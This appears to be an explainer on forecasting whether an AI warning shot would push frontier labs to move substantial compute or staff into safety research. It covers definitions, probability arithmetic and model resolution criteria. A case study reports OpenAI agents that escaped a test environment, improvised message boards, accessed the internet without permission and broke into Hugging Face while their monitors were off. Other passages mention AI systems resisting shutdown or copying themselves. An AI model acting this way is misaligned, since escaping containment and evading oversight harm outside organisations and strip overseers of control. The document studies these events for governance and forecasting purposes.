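# Forecasting whether an AI warning shot would lead labs to move substantial resources into safety research

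## Warning shots and the forecasting question

The forecasting question is how likely a frontier lab is to move a large share of its resources into safety research after a warning shot involving one of its own AI systems. Writers on AI risk use "warning shot" to mean an AI incident or demonstration that gives visible evidence of a larger danger while leaving time to respond. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. Their resources are money, staff and compute (the processing power used for training and experiments). Safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not.

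Several groups already make plans that depend on how labs would respond to a warning shot, often without estimating the probabilities. A philanthropic funder has to choose between paying for safety research now and saving money for the months after an incident, when labs might be bidding for the same researchers. A policymaker who expects labs to correct themselves has less reason to write rules in advance. Lab staff may wonder whether to prepare a research plan and a compute request now, so that both are ready if an incident gets the leadership's attention. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, includes among its open questions how AI projects and the US government should respond to a warning shot, and how one could lead to useful changes.

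### Where the term comes from

*What is a "warning shot"?*, an entry in the online AI risk reference AISafety.info, traces the term's first use in the field to alignment researcher Paul Christiano's March 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. Christiano describes a world in which training has produced some AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Early on, they mostly make themselves useful and look harmless. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated corporation takes the money and runs, or a law enforcement system defends itself when people try to switch it off. People broadly understand the problem, but they cannot measure how large it is, and fixing it is expensive. Christiano writes that there may therefore be no real response "until we have a clear warning shot". He adds, in a point later discussions often drop, that if people are good at fixing small failures early, the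 medium-sized ones that would have served as warnings may never happen.

In the essay, Christiano claims that a warning shot may be necessary for a response, but he does not claim that one would be sufficient. Some later writers have read the essay as saying that it would be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, cites Christiano for the prediction that a limited disaster will bring about global cooperation, then uses a model of the AI race to argue that a warning shot alone would change little.

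Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) used the term more technically, for cases in which weaker AI systems seek power in ways their designers did not intend, including cases that researchers see only in contained tests. Carlsmith would rather have warning shots early, because early ones are easier to control and leave more time to work out what they mean. The definition above includes time to respond because a lab could not reorganise its research budget around an event that revealed the danger a week before the point of no return.

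### Definition by event and definition by response

Carlsmith identifies warning shots by what happened. Others do too, but they count only events in which people widely perceive AI to have caused a very large amount of destruction. Under any of these definitions, someone could in principle check whether a warning shot had occurred without knowing how anyone responded.

The rival approach defines a warning shot by its effect on people. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, required an event to make a substantial fraction of the relevant people, such as governments and AI researchers, much more worried about existential risk from AI. Kokotajlo defined "substantial" as more than half of those who had been sceptical or dismissive. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* similarly requires, for a "convincing" warning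 shot, that more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. The AISafety.info entry also describes a warning shot by its effect, as an event that "inspires greatly increased concern".

Defining a warning shot by the response it produces has odd results. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, one commenter noted that a really well-written book on AI safety could count as a warning shot, because it could have the required effect. Another objected that COVID-19 would probably fail the equivalent test for pandemics, and that under such a strict standard there might never again be a warning shot for any existential risk. The essayist Gwern goes further in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, which discusses the public reaction to "Sydney", the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened some of its users. Gwern calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation",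 and argues that the usual definition is circular because it amounts to waiting for whatever event will persuade the person who is waiting.

Gwern's objection also partly applies to definitions based on events. People will disagree about whether a failure is evidence of a larger danger or a minor bug that has been patched. A forecaster can limit this problem by writing down observable conditions beforehand, such as a lab publicly confirming that a model left its test environment without permission. These conditions, called the question's resolution criteria, settle whether the incident took place but not what it means.

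The Forecasting Research Institute treated an event and the response to it separately in an experiment that ran from May 2022 to October 2023. *Conditional trees*, which summarizes that work, lists a question that combines large-scale deaths from AI with an "ineffectual response". That combination could hardly count as a warning shot under Kokotajlo's definition, but it is one of the outcomes that funders and policymakers most need to know about.

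### Conditional probability

The quantity to forecast is the conditional probability P(R|W), the probability that a lab makes a large reallocation to safety research (R) given that a warning shot has occurred at that lab (W). As a working threshold, a reallocation is large if the lab's safety share at least doubles within 12 months and stays there for another 12 months. The safety share is the fraction of the lab's research and development compute, or of its research staff, that goes to safety research.

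Counts make this easier to see. Imagine 100 versions of the next few years at one lab. The numbers are invented.

| | Large reallocation | No large reallocation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning shot | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| No warning shot | 3 | 57 | 60 |
| Total | 11 | 89 | 100 |

P(R|W) uses only the top row, the 40 versions with a warning shot. A large reallocation follows in 8 of them, so P(R|W) is 8/40, or 20%. The reverse probability, P(W|R), uses only the first column. Of the 11 versions with a large reallocation, 8 had a warning shot, so P(W|R) is about 73%. The two are easy to confuse. Someone who studies companies that overhauled their safety work, and finds that most of them had an accident first, has estimated something like P(W|R). Estimating P(R|W) also requires counting the companies that had an accident and carried on much as before, and those rarely become case studies.

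The same table shows how the forecast changes when a warning shot is defined by the response to it. Suppose that 10 of the 40 incidents changed the minds of most sceptics, and that all 8 reallocations came after one of those 10. Under Kokotajlo's definition, only those 10 count as warning shots, so the conditional probability rises from 20% to 80%. The lab is no more responsive than before; the probability rises because the other 30 incidents are no longer counted. If the required response includes the lab's own spending, only 8 incidents count and the probability is 100% by definition. Kokotajlo's definition doesn't require a change in spending, since people can change their minds without changing a budget, but it still moves the probability towards 100%.

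The higher figure also does not make a reallocation more likely overall. Warning shots are now rarer, 10 in 100 instead of 40 in 100, and 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08. But the forecaster can no longer use the estimate when it matters, because just after an incident lab staff know roughly what the model did but not yet whether half the world's sceptics will change their minds. From here on, "warning shot" therefore covers only events that people can recognise as warning shots before they know the response.

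### Given a warning shot, or because of one

P(R|W) is the right number for someone who takes the warning shot as given, like the lab employee who has a plan ready for one. A funder drawing up a five-year budget doesn't know whether a warning shot will occur, so they need the joint probability that one occurs and a large reallocation follows it. This is P(W and R) = P(W) × P(R|W), which is 8 in 100 in the table.

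*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 analysis, assesses a joint probability of this kind. It considers the chance of a "successful" warning shot, one that both occurs and leads to effective action, and concludes that there may well never be one. The action it considers is restraint on AI development itself, which requires far more than one company doubling its safety share. The joint probability could also be low either because a warning shot is unlikely or because an effective response is unlikely, and it matters which. For a pandemic that someone creates with AI's help, the paper's main doubts are about the response, because investigators might never establish AI's role and governments might respond by using more AI for pandemic preparedness. Someone could share those doubts and still think such a pandemic quite likely.

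Neither number measures the warning shot's causal effect, which is the probability that a lab makes a large reallocation if the incident happens, minus the probability that the same lab makes one at the same time if it does not.

Suppose a lab spends 6% of its research and development compute on safety. In January its board approves a plan to reach 12% by December, with increases starting in April. In March one of the lab's models breaks out of a test environment, and newspapers report it. The share reaches 12% by December and stays there throughout the next year. A forecast question on whether a large reallocation followed the warning shot correctly resolves yes. But suppose the plan had a 70% chance of surviving the year's budget disputes without the incident and an 80% chance with it. The probability of a reallocation given a warning shot, P(R|W), is then 80% for this lab, but the warning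 shot raised that probability by 10 percentage points. It would be a mistake to credit the incident with the whole increase in safety compute just because the increase came afterward.

Subtracting the 5% in the table's second row (3 of 60) from the 20% in the first gives the causal effect of a warning shot only if the versions with and without one are otherwise alike, and with real labs there are reasons to doubt this. A lab that monitors its models closely will catch more failures, and it probably would have spent more on safety anyway. This makes warning shots look more effective than they are. Christiano's point about fixing small failures early suggests a bias in the opposite direction. The most careful labs may have few incidents to report, which leaves less careful labs over-represented among those that report incidents, and a careless lab may be slow to reallocate resources. It is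 hard to say in general which bias is larger.

The distinction matters most to people who can influence whether a warning becomes public. A researcher deciding whether to publicise a frightening test result should care about the causal effect and hardly at all about P(R|W). A funder who only wants to know how much safety research labs will do in the year after an incident doesn't need to know what caused the increase.

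### Learning from past cases

There have been few large AI incidents, so any estimate has to rely on other kinds of events. The reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to count as evidence. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that set. For example, if 3 of 12 comparable companies doubled their safety effort after an accident, the base rate is 25%. AISafety.info compares an AI warning shot to the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and to the COVID-19 pandemic. *Warning shots*, a 2026 post, argues that past disasters are a bad reference class because a single AI incident could kill everyone, including politicians, which gives people who understand this a motive to act that earlier disasters did not.

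Many of the relevant cases are near misses, failures that could have caused serious harm but did not because of luck or a late safeguard. Gwern points out that people can read a near miss as proof that the danger is real or that it was overblown. A near miss that nobody outside the organization hears about is not yet a warning shot, because it gives no visible evidence.

### The incidents that count

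Four kinds of incident fall under the definition, and they differ a good deal in who learns of them and how.

Commenters on *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, a post from December 2020, disagreed about whether a failure that harms nobody, such as one caught inside a lab, should count as a warning shot. One thought that someone would have to die or millions of dollars be lost, because the purpose of a warning shot was to wake up people who ignore ordinary evidence. Another accepted anything that could create agreement among experts, such as an AI agent in a boat-racing game that misbehaved because its reward was badly specified. The broader definition suits forecasting better, because the forecast is about the decisions of lab leaders, who may hear of such failures first. However, outsiders can count only the failures that labs disclose.

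Limited harm to outsiders covers theft, damage or disruption that a society absorbs without much trouble. The same discussion includes the case of an AI system that tricks a chief executive into handing over the company's money. The *Warning shots* post applies the term to the Hugging Face incident, one of the OpenAI containment failures of 2026.

Mass harm means many deaths or enormous economic damage, short of an unrecoverable disaster. The evidence may be unclear even at this scale, because the harm does not become a warning shot until somebody connects it to AI. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* imagines a case in which an AI system in charge of intensive-care machines kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty firmware update, and much of the public has moved on by the time investigators find the true cause.

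In a laboratory demonstration, researchers try to show that a model can or will do something dangerous, such as copy itself to other machines and avoid being shut down. The result is evidence about the model, but sceptics can point out that the setting is artificial. One participant in the 2020 discussion said that having studied reactor meltdowns in the lab is different from having Chernobyl as an example.

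A single figure for P(R|W) averages over all four kinds of incident, and their relative frequency can affect the average more than the probability for any one kind. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that nine in ten warning shots are failures caught inside a lab, each with a 5% chance of leading to a large reallocation, and that the tenth is a case of mass harm with a 50% chance. The average is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%, nearly double the probability for the common kind and less than a fifth of the probability for the rare one.

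## Defining a large reallocation so that a forecast can be scored

Suppose that, a year after a warning shot, a lab has hired 40 safety researchers, built an expensive system to monitor its own models and tripled its total compute. Two forecasters who accept these facts could still disagree about whether the lab made a large reallocation to safety research. They can avoid this by agreeing before the incident on which resource to count, what work counts as safety research, how big the change must be, how soon it must come and how long it must last, and which labs must make it.

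The working threshold is met if the lab that had the incident at least doubles its safety share within 12 months and keeps it at or above that level for 12 more. A stricter version also requires at least one other frontier lab to do the same. The stricter outcome cannot be more likely than the main one, because it includes the main one's requirement. If the stricter version instead counted any two labs, two rivals could meet it while the lab that had the incident did nothing.

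Doubling is a convention, and it treats labs unequally. A lab that starts at 0.5% can double its share by giving one team some extra chips, while a lab that starts at 30% would have to reorganise itself. A fixed level, such as 25% of research compute, would avoid this problem, but it would test whether labs do enough safety research rather than whether the incident made them do more. The time limits are also a compromise. The first 12 months give most labs at least one annual budget to change, and the second 12 months rule out a burst of emergency work that ends when the press loses interest. However, it may not be possible to score the forecast until two years after the incident.

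### Compute, staff or money

Compute is the easiest of the three to check. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". A lab can log which job ran on which chips and for how long. Safety researchers also compete with other teams for those chips, so a higher safety share usually means that the lab turned down another team's request.

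Measuring only compute can miss a real response. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports Anthropic's caution that safety research often needs far less compute than training a frontier model. A lab could move 50 of its best people into safety after an incident and barely change its compute share.

Counting staff would catch that, but many researchers work on both safety and capabilities, and job titles are easy to change. Headcount also means less as AI systems take over research. IT之家 reports Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Park (2026) notes in a Korean summary of the figures, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, that about 30,000 agents were working at the same time on one internal platform alone. Money is the weakest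 measure, because a dollar figure may cover several years, include grants to outsiders, or value the lab's own chips at a price the lab chooses.

The forecaster has to pick one resource in advance, because letting a judge choose later between compute and staff would give the question two chances to resolve yes. If each share had a 15% chance of doubling and the two were independent, the chance that at least one doubled would be 1 − 0.85², or about 28%. They are probably correlated, which would put the true figure between 15% and 28%, but nobody would know where. The criteria at the end of this section use compute, or staff if no compute baseline exists.

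### What counts as safety research

Labs use "safety" for a wide range of work. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists four areas: security (preventing theft or sabotage of its models), safeguards (preventing dangerous uses), alignment (ensuring that the models do not cause harm on their own) and policy. Alignment research clearly counts here, but security and policy do not. Safeguards work counts only if it is research, such as inventing a better way to catch a deceptive model. Running the finished monitor is an operating cost, so the safety share excludes the roughly 20% compute overhead reported for OpenAI's new monitoring (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

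The definition of safety research can by itself decide whether the forecast comes true. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies publish how they use their compute, and give an invented example. Research on capabilities takes 64% of the company's compute, research with minimal effect on capabilities takes 4%, and classifiers that check for misuse take another 4%. The rest serves customers or sits idle. If the second category stands for safety research, the safety share is 4/(64 + 4), or 5.9%. Adding the misuse classifiers to both the safety work and the total gives 8/72, or 11.1%, so the company could nearly double its safety share just by changing the definition.

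Some work advances both safety and capabilities. For example, a training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is good for safety and also makes a better product. Larsen and Dean count anything with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) similarly would rather label harmless work as capabilities than let capabilities work pass as something else. Both proposals are for limits on capabilities compute, which would give companies a reason to relabel projects. A lab under pressure after a warning shot would have a similar reason, since relabelling is the easiest way to double its safety share.

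The strict rule understates the safety share, but that matters less for a forecast about change. If the rule leaves out two-fifths of safety work both before and after the incident, a true rise from 10% to 20% appears as a rise from 6% to 12%, which is still a doubling. The error cancels only if the rule stays the same, so whoever resolves the question should apply the old definition to the new data, even if the lab has since adopted a better one.

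### The best public baseline

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes measures of how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how labs use their compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute in the week of July 13 to 20, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. No other frontier lab seems to have published a comparable figure.

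Anthropic calls the 6% estimate conservative. According to IT之家, it excludes work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the separate compute that runs safety classifiers. The definition of safety research used here also excludes both, so 6% is a reasonable starting value for Anthropic's safety share. It would be a poor guess for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which may have different priorities and would probably define the categories differently.

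Anthropic also reported that safety made up about 12% of the part of its research and development that AI carries out. If an article next year compared a new 12% figure of this kind with the old 6%, it would seem to show a large reallocation, even though Anthropic's figures for the two measures were already 12% and 6% in the same week of July 2026.

One week is also a short sample, so the safety share can change without anyone deciding anything about safety. Suppose safety research uses 6 units of compute every week. In a week when other research uses 94 units, the safety share is 6%. If a large training run then ends and other research drops to 44 units, the share rises to 6/50, or 12%. Averaging over a quarter would smooth out much of this variation, though perhaps not the effect of the longest training runs.

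Outsiders cannot yet check the 6%. According to Park, a check would require Anthropic to publish its category definitions alongside the numbers, and someone to re-run its classifier, the program that sorts the workloads, on a random sample. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators from several organizations monitor measures like these from inside the company.

### When the budget doubles and the share falls

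A fast-growing lab can spend much more on safety research while giving it a lower priority. In this invented example, a lab starts at Anthropic's 6% and triples its total research compute in a year.

| | Before the incident | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research and development compute | 100 | 300 | × 3 |
| Safety research | 6 | 12 | × 2 |
| Everything else | 94 | 288 | × 3.1 |
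| Safety share | 6% | 4% | down by a third |

The lab could truthfully announce that it had doubled its safety compute. But it would have needed 18 units to keep the safety share at 6%, and 36 units, six times the original amount, to meet the threshold. In general, if total research compute grows by a factor of *g*, safety compute has to grow by a factor of at least 2*g* to meet the threshold. The research group Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, so either company could easily double its safety compute while the share going to safety fell.

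The threshold uses safety's share of compute because the forecast is about whether a lab changes its priorities, and a growing lab can add safety compute without changing them. Someone who thinks the danger grows with the models' capabilities will also care more about whether safety research keeps pace than about the amount of compute it gets. There is still a decent case for counting the amount. If an experiment needs 1,000 chips, a safety team with 1,000 chips can run it, however many chips the other teams have. A funder who wants to know how much safety research will get done should therefore care about the 6 extra units.

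The share can mislead in the other direction too. In Larsen and Dean's second example, the same company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19%, mostly to serve more customers, and raises non-capabilities research from 4% to 11%. The safety share of research compute rises from 6% to 37%. Had non-capabilities research stayed at 4%, the share would still have risen to 4/23, or 17%, with no additional compute for safety. The threshold would count that increase as a large reallocation, so whoever resolves the question should publish the amounts next to the shares.

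The source of the extra compute also matters a little, and Gan (2026) models this choice in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. A lab that uses 6 of its 100 units of research compute for safety can raise that share to 12% by moving 6 units from capability research. If it instead takes compute from serving customers, it needs about 6.8 units, because total research compute also grows.

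### Subtracting the earlier trend

A lab's safety share may already have been rising before the incident. Suppose the share was 4% a year before a warning shot and rose by half a percentage point each quarter, reaching 6% in the last quarter before it. A year after the incident, the share is 12%. The threshold is a doubling of the share, regardless of trend, so the question resolves yes. But the share would have reached 8% if the earlier trend had continued, so only 4 of the 6 percentage points gained since the incident are above the trend.

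The answer depends on how the forecaster extends the trend. The share grew by half over the year before the incident, from 4% to 6%. If it had grown by half again, it would have reached 9%, leaving 3 points unexplained instead of 4. Five quarterly figures are too few to show which projection is better, so it makes sense to report both. A trend-adjusted version of the question could require the share to reach twice the projected level, which here would be 16% or 18%, well above what this lab reached.

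The forecaster can also compare the lab with similar labs that had no incident. If their safety share rose from 5% to 7% over the same year, subtracting those 2 points from the 6-point rise again leaves 4. This removes the effect of changes across the whole industry, such as a new law or cheaper chips. It works badly if the other labs responded to the same warning shot, because the subtraction then removes part of the effect it is meant to measure. This can happen in AI. Park describes how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in September 2026, citing as one reason an incident at OpenAI in which agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

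None of these calculations is possible yet, because the public data covers a single week at one lab, which can't show a trend. Regular figures from several labs would help even if no incident happened for years, because nobody can reconstruct a reliable baseline from press releases after an incident.

### Announcements and delivery

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. This is the best-known case of a lab promising a specific amount of compute for safety research, but the pledge did not follow a warning shot, so it is not evidence about P(R|W).

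The phrase "secured to date" limited the pledge to 20% of the compute OpenAI had lined up by July 2023. If the company's compute grew tenfold during the four years, that amount would be only 2% of the later total. OpenAI also did not specify how much the team would get each year, so it could have given the team very little at first and still claimed to be on schedule.

In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that it had sometimes struggled for compute. Later that month Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune*, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. These accounts come from people who had mostly lost an internal argument, and OpenAI did not publish figures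 that could confirm or refute them. Still, a forecasting question that counted announcements would have resolved yes in July 2023, while one based on delivered compute would very probably have resolved no.

Scoring delivery requires someone to see the figures. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors verify the reports. In the web version of the related proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to confirm a cut in capabilities research from 64% of compute to 19%, but it may be too coarse for safety research. If the 6% refers to a company's total compute, it is larger than the 4% that goes to non-capabilities research in their example.

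Confidentiality is another obstacle. When the independent evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, although METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company did this to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. A forecast question can work around this by asking an evaluator only for a yes or no, such as whether the safety share at least doubled. A lab may be willing to release that answer even if it would never publish the underlying numbers.

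Some labs will publish no figures, and the rule for missing data can greatly change the result. If 20 of 100 warning shots lead to a large reallocation, the true rate is 20%. Suppose the labs that reallocated are proud of it, and 16 of the 20 publish their figures, while only 24 of the other 80 do. If the question is void whenever figures are missing, 16 of the 40 remaining cases resolve yes, or 40%. If missing figures count as a no, 16 of all 100 cases resolve yes, or 16%. The second rule comes closer with these numbers, but it would do badly if labs rarely published anything. A panel that must judge each case on the available evidence will make mistakes, but it avoids building either bias into the rules.

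### Leo Gao's question

The closest existing forecast question is *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?*, which AI researcher Leo Gao wrote for Manifold, a prediction market that mainly uses play money. To count, a single event must directly cause several major AI organizations to change direction sharply, at the same time, and put substantially more effort into alignment. Several small events with a cumulative effect would not count, nor would an event that caused only one organization to do this.

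The question gives two conflicting minimums for the number of labs. One sentence accepts a small subset if it contains "more than 2" labs, which means at least three. A later sentence requires "at least two" from a list of OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta AI Research, Google, Microsoft and BAAI, a research institute in Beijing. The list omits Anthropic but includes both Google and DeepMind, which Google owns, so one company's decision might count as two labs.

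The examples of a sharp change are loose as well. One is a public statement that calls the event a warning shot and announces a shift in priorities, so a lab could qualify without moving any compute. Another is that a lab stops publishing capabilities research, which it may also do to protect trade secrets. Gao decides ambiguous cases according to the spirit of the question.

Traders had to guess how Gao would use that judgement. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, one commenter suggested that the company's eight-month wait to release it might count as a change in strategic behaviour. The reply was that it would not, because the wait continued a gradual development, no single event had caused it and no other lab had suddenly shifted. That seems right, but it is not obvious from the wording alone.

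While the market *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?* was open, its price was 16% at one point and 18% at another. These prices cover the chance that a suitable event happens and that several labs respond to it, which makes them closer to the joint probability P(W and R) for a multi-lab response. They are not estimates of P(R|W), which can't be worked out from the price without knowing how likely traders thought the event was. At a price of 18%, the implied chance of the required response given the event would be 20% if traders gave the event a 90% chance of happening, and 60% if they gave it a 30% chance.

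The events of 2026 are hard to score under this question. Before the deadline, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and OpenAI had paused some of its frontier training, according to Constantin. A pause could count as a sharp change of direction, but it does not by itself increase effort on alignment. Amodei called for a slowdown, but his company is not on Gao's list. A yes would also require a sharp change at another listed organization, and someone would have to trace that change to the same event.

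A narrower question leaves less room for dispute. Manifold's *Will we see the first lethal strike by generative AI before 2027?* sets a deadline to the minute, requires credible reporting, and counts a strike as a yes even if a human was watching, as long as the system fired before they intervened. It would be hard to write a question about a lab's priorities that precisely, but most of the gaps in Gao's wording are avoidable.

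### Model resolution criteria

The following criteria are for a question about a containment failure. Questions about mass harm or laboratory demonstrations would each need their own opening conditions but could keep the other criteria.

1. The question opens if, during 2027, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI publicly confirms that one of its AI systems left a test environment without permission or gained unauthorised access to another organization's computers. The first such incident counts. If there is none, the question is void.
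2. The measure is the share of the lab's research and development compute that goes to safety research, averaged over a calendar quarter. Safety research means research to make AI systems behave as intended or to detect when they do not. It excludes security patching, product moderation, the running cost of monitoring, and work that also improves capabilities.
3. The baseline is the last full quarter before the incident. If nobody can establish a compute share for that quarter, the share of research staff replaces it in every later comparison.
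4. The question resolves yes if the share reaches at least twice the baseline in a quarter that ends within 12 months of the incident, and stays at or above that level in each of the next four quarters. Otherwise it resolves no.
5. Pledges, announcements and new team names do not count. If the lab changes its definition of safety research, the judges apply the earlier definition to both periods.
6. The judges use audited figures if they exist, then a yes-or-no statement from an outside evaluator with access to the lab's records, then the lab's own figures. If all of these are missing, a panel of three people, named before the question opens, decides which answer is more likely from staff lists, interviews and press reports.
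7. The judges publish the amount of safety compute as well as the share, if they have it, along with any trend over the year before the incident. Neither changes the resolution.
8. The stricter variant resolves yes if the main question does and at least one other lab on the list, under separate ownership, meets the same threshold over the same period, measured from its own baseline.
9. The judges give a provisional answer 15 months after the incident and a final one no later than 27 months after it, which allows three months for late figures.

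## The chain from an incident to a changed budget

Once a forecaster has decided what counts as a large reallocation, one way to estimate its probability is to break the path from incident to budget into links, estimate each one, and multiply. The most direct path has six:

1. Someone at the lab notices the event, and word of it reaches the leaders.
2. People who can put pressure on the leaders learn of it.
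3. Leaders and outsiders attribute it to how the AI behaves, rather than to ordinary security flaws or to misuse by a person.
4. The leaders conclude that their existing safety research is inadequate.
5. They move resources into research, and not only into patches and monitoring.
6. The change lasts.

The best-documented case to try these on is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, which happened during a cybersecurity test of OpenAI's models.

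### Who finds out

At OpenAI, the first link failed for weeks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an AI agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The leaders who dealt with it did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant, so staff repaired the affected software and restarted the tests. Within days the agents had a new message board and were inside Hugging Face. Jackson and Ford count several missed chances of this kind in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026).

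This link fails if nobody monitors the system in question, or if the people who see something odd file it as a technical fault. A forecaster can look at which workloads a lab monitors, who has the authority to stop one, and how long past warnings took to reach the lab's leaders. OpenAI says that its monitors, which were not running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if they had been. It has since extended the monitors and written clearer rules for escalating concerns, so the first link is probably stronger now than it was during this incident.

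Outsiders are much more likely to learn of an incident if it harms one of them. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the local police before it knew whose models were responsible. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, five days before OpenAI disclosed its part. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, the public could have learned of the incident only from OpenAI or a leak.

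Reporting rules help only somewhat. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes an EU code of practice that requires signatories to report incidents as part of managing serious risks, but it cites an OECD finding that definitions of an AI incident vary widely. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds similar inconsistency in how organizations monitor and report incidents. A lab that doesn't want to report a near miss can therefore often find a definition that excludes it.

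Press coverage, resignations, questions from large customers and official inquiries are easily observed signs that the second link has held. By November 2026 it had clearly held in OpenAI's case. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of four individual states.

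### What people think went wrong

People who agree on the facts of an incident can still disagree about what kind of failure it was. Booth reported the Hugging Face incident as a loss of control over an AI system. Four days later, in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), a former head of the US cybersecurity agency urged companies' security chiefs to warn their boards. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "watershed moment for cybersecurity" because it showed what ordinary attackers would soon be able to do. If leaders settle on the cybersecurity reading, the obvious response is to buy better defences, and the safety share need not change.

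*The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that OpenAI first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue". The company later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks. A forecaster who judged the third link in the first week might have dismissed it too early.

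Some experimental evidence suggests that people readily blame the AI. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On average, they scored the AI 80.4 and the user 42.2 for causing the harm, and 78.4 and 45 for blame. However, the study compares an AI with its user, so it offers little evidence about whether a lab's leaders would see an incident as a research problem or a security hole.

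Blaming the AI can also shield the lab from blame. Nguyen and colleagues argue that talk of "rogue" agents draws investigators' attention away from the environment the company designed and the decisions its managers made. If so, leaders could agree that a model misbehaved and still treat it as a freak event. The third link holds only if people trace the failure to the model's behaviour, and that behaviour to how the lab trains and tests its models. Useful signs include which team leads the investigation and which documents investigators request.

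The fourth link fails if leaders accept all this but think they already have the solution. OpenAI's investigators found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could drop more than 100-fold when the models ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Together with the finding about the monitors, this suggests the fairly comfortable conclusion that the existing methods work and OpenAI only has to apply them in more places. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company sees its problem as "mostly prosaic". But OpenAI also called the incident a warning shot and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment, which suggests that it was not completely satisfied.

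*Will there be warning shots?*, from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more pessimistic about labs in general. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers worked out the probable causes and changed the spacecraft. The companion argues that when an AI misbehaves, the lab instead retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. Leaders who see the behaviour disappear then have little reason to think their research falls short. OpenAI went further in this case. Its investigators identified four patterns behind the incident, including persistence on tasks that seemed impossible.

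The best evidence on the fourth link would be a lab admitting that it does not know how to solve a problem, especially if the lab delays a product until it finds a solution. Commercial rivalry probably matters more here than at any earlier link.

### From repairs to research

In its first statement, OpenAI listed tighter controls on its infrastructure, a joint investigation with Hugging Face, work on the software flaw and stronger protections for future tests. Most of these measures are necessary, but almost none are safety research. By late August the company had also "redirected staff to work on security, safety, and alignment", but it did not say how many people moved or how they were divided among the three areas.

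The compute figures have the same gap. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a figure for the compute used for monitoring but not for alignment research, where the company says only that it will keep investing "aggressively". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is putting more compute into understanding how its systems reason and act. That would count as safety research, but the increase could be any size. OpenAI also told Axios that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, which complicates any estimate of the incident's causal effect.

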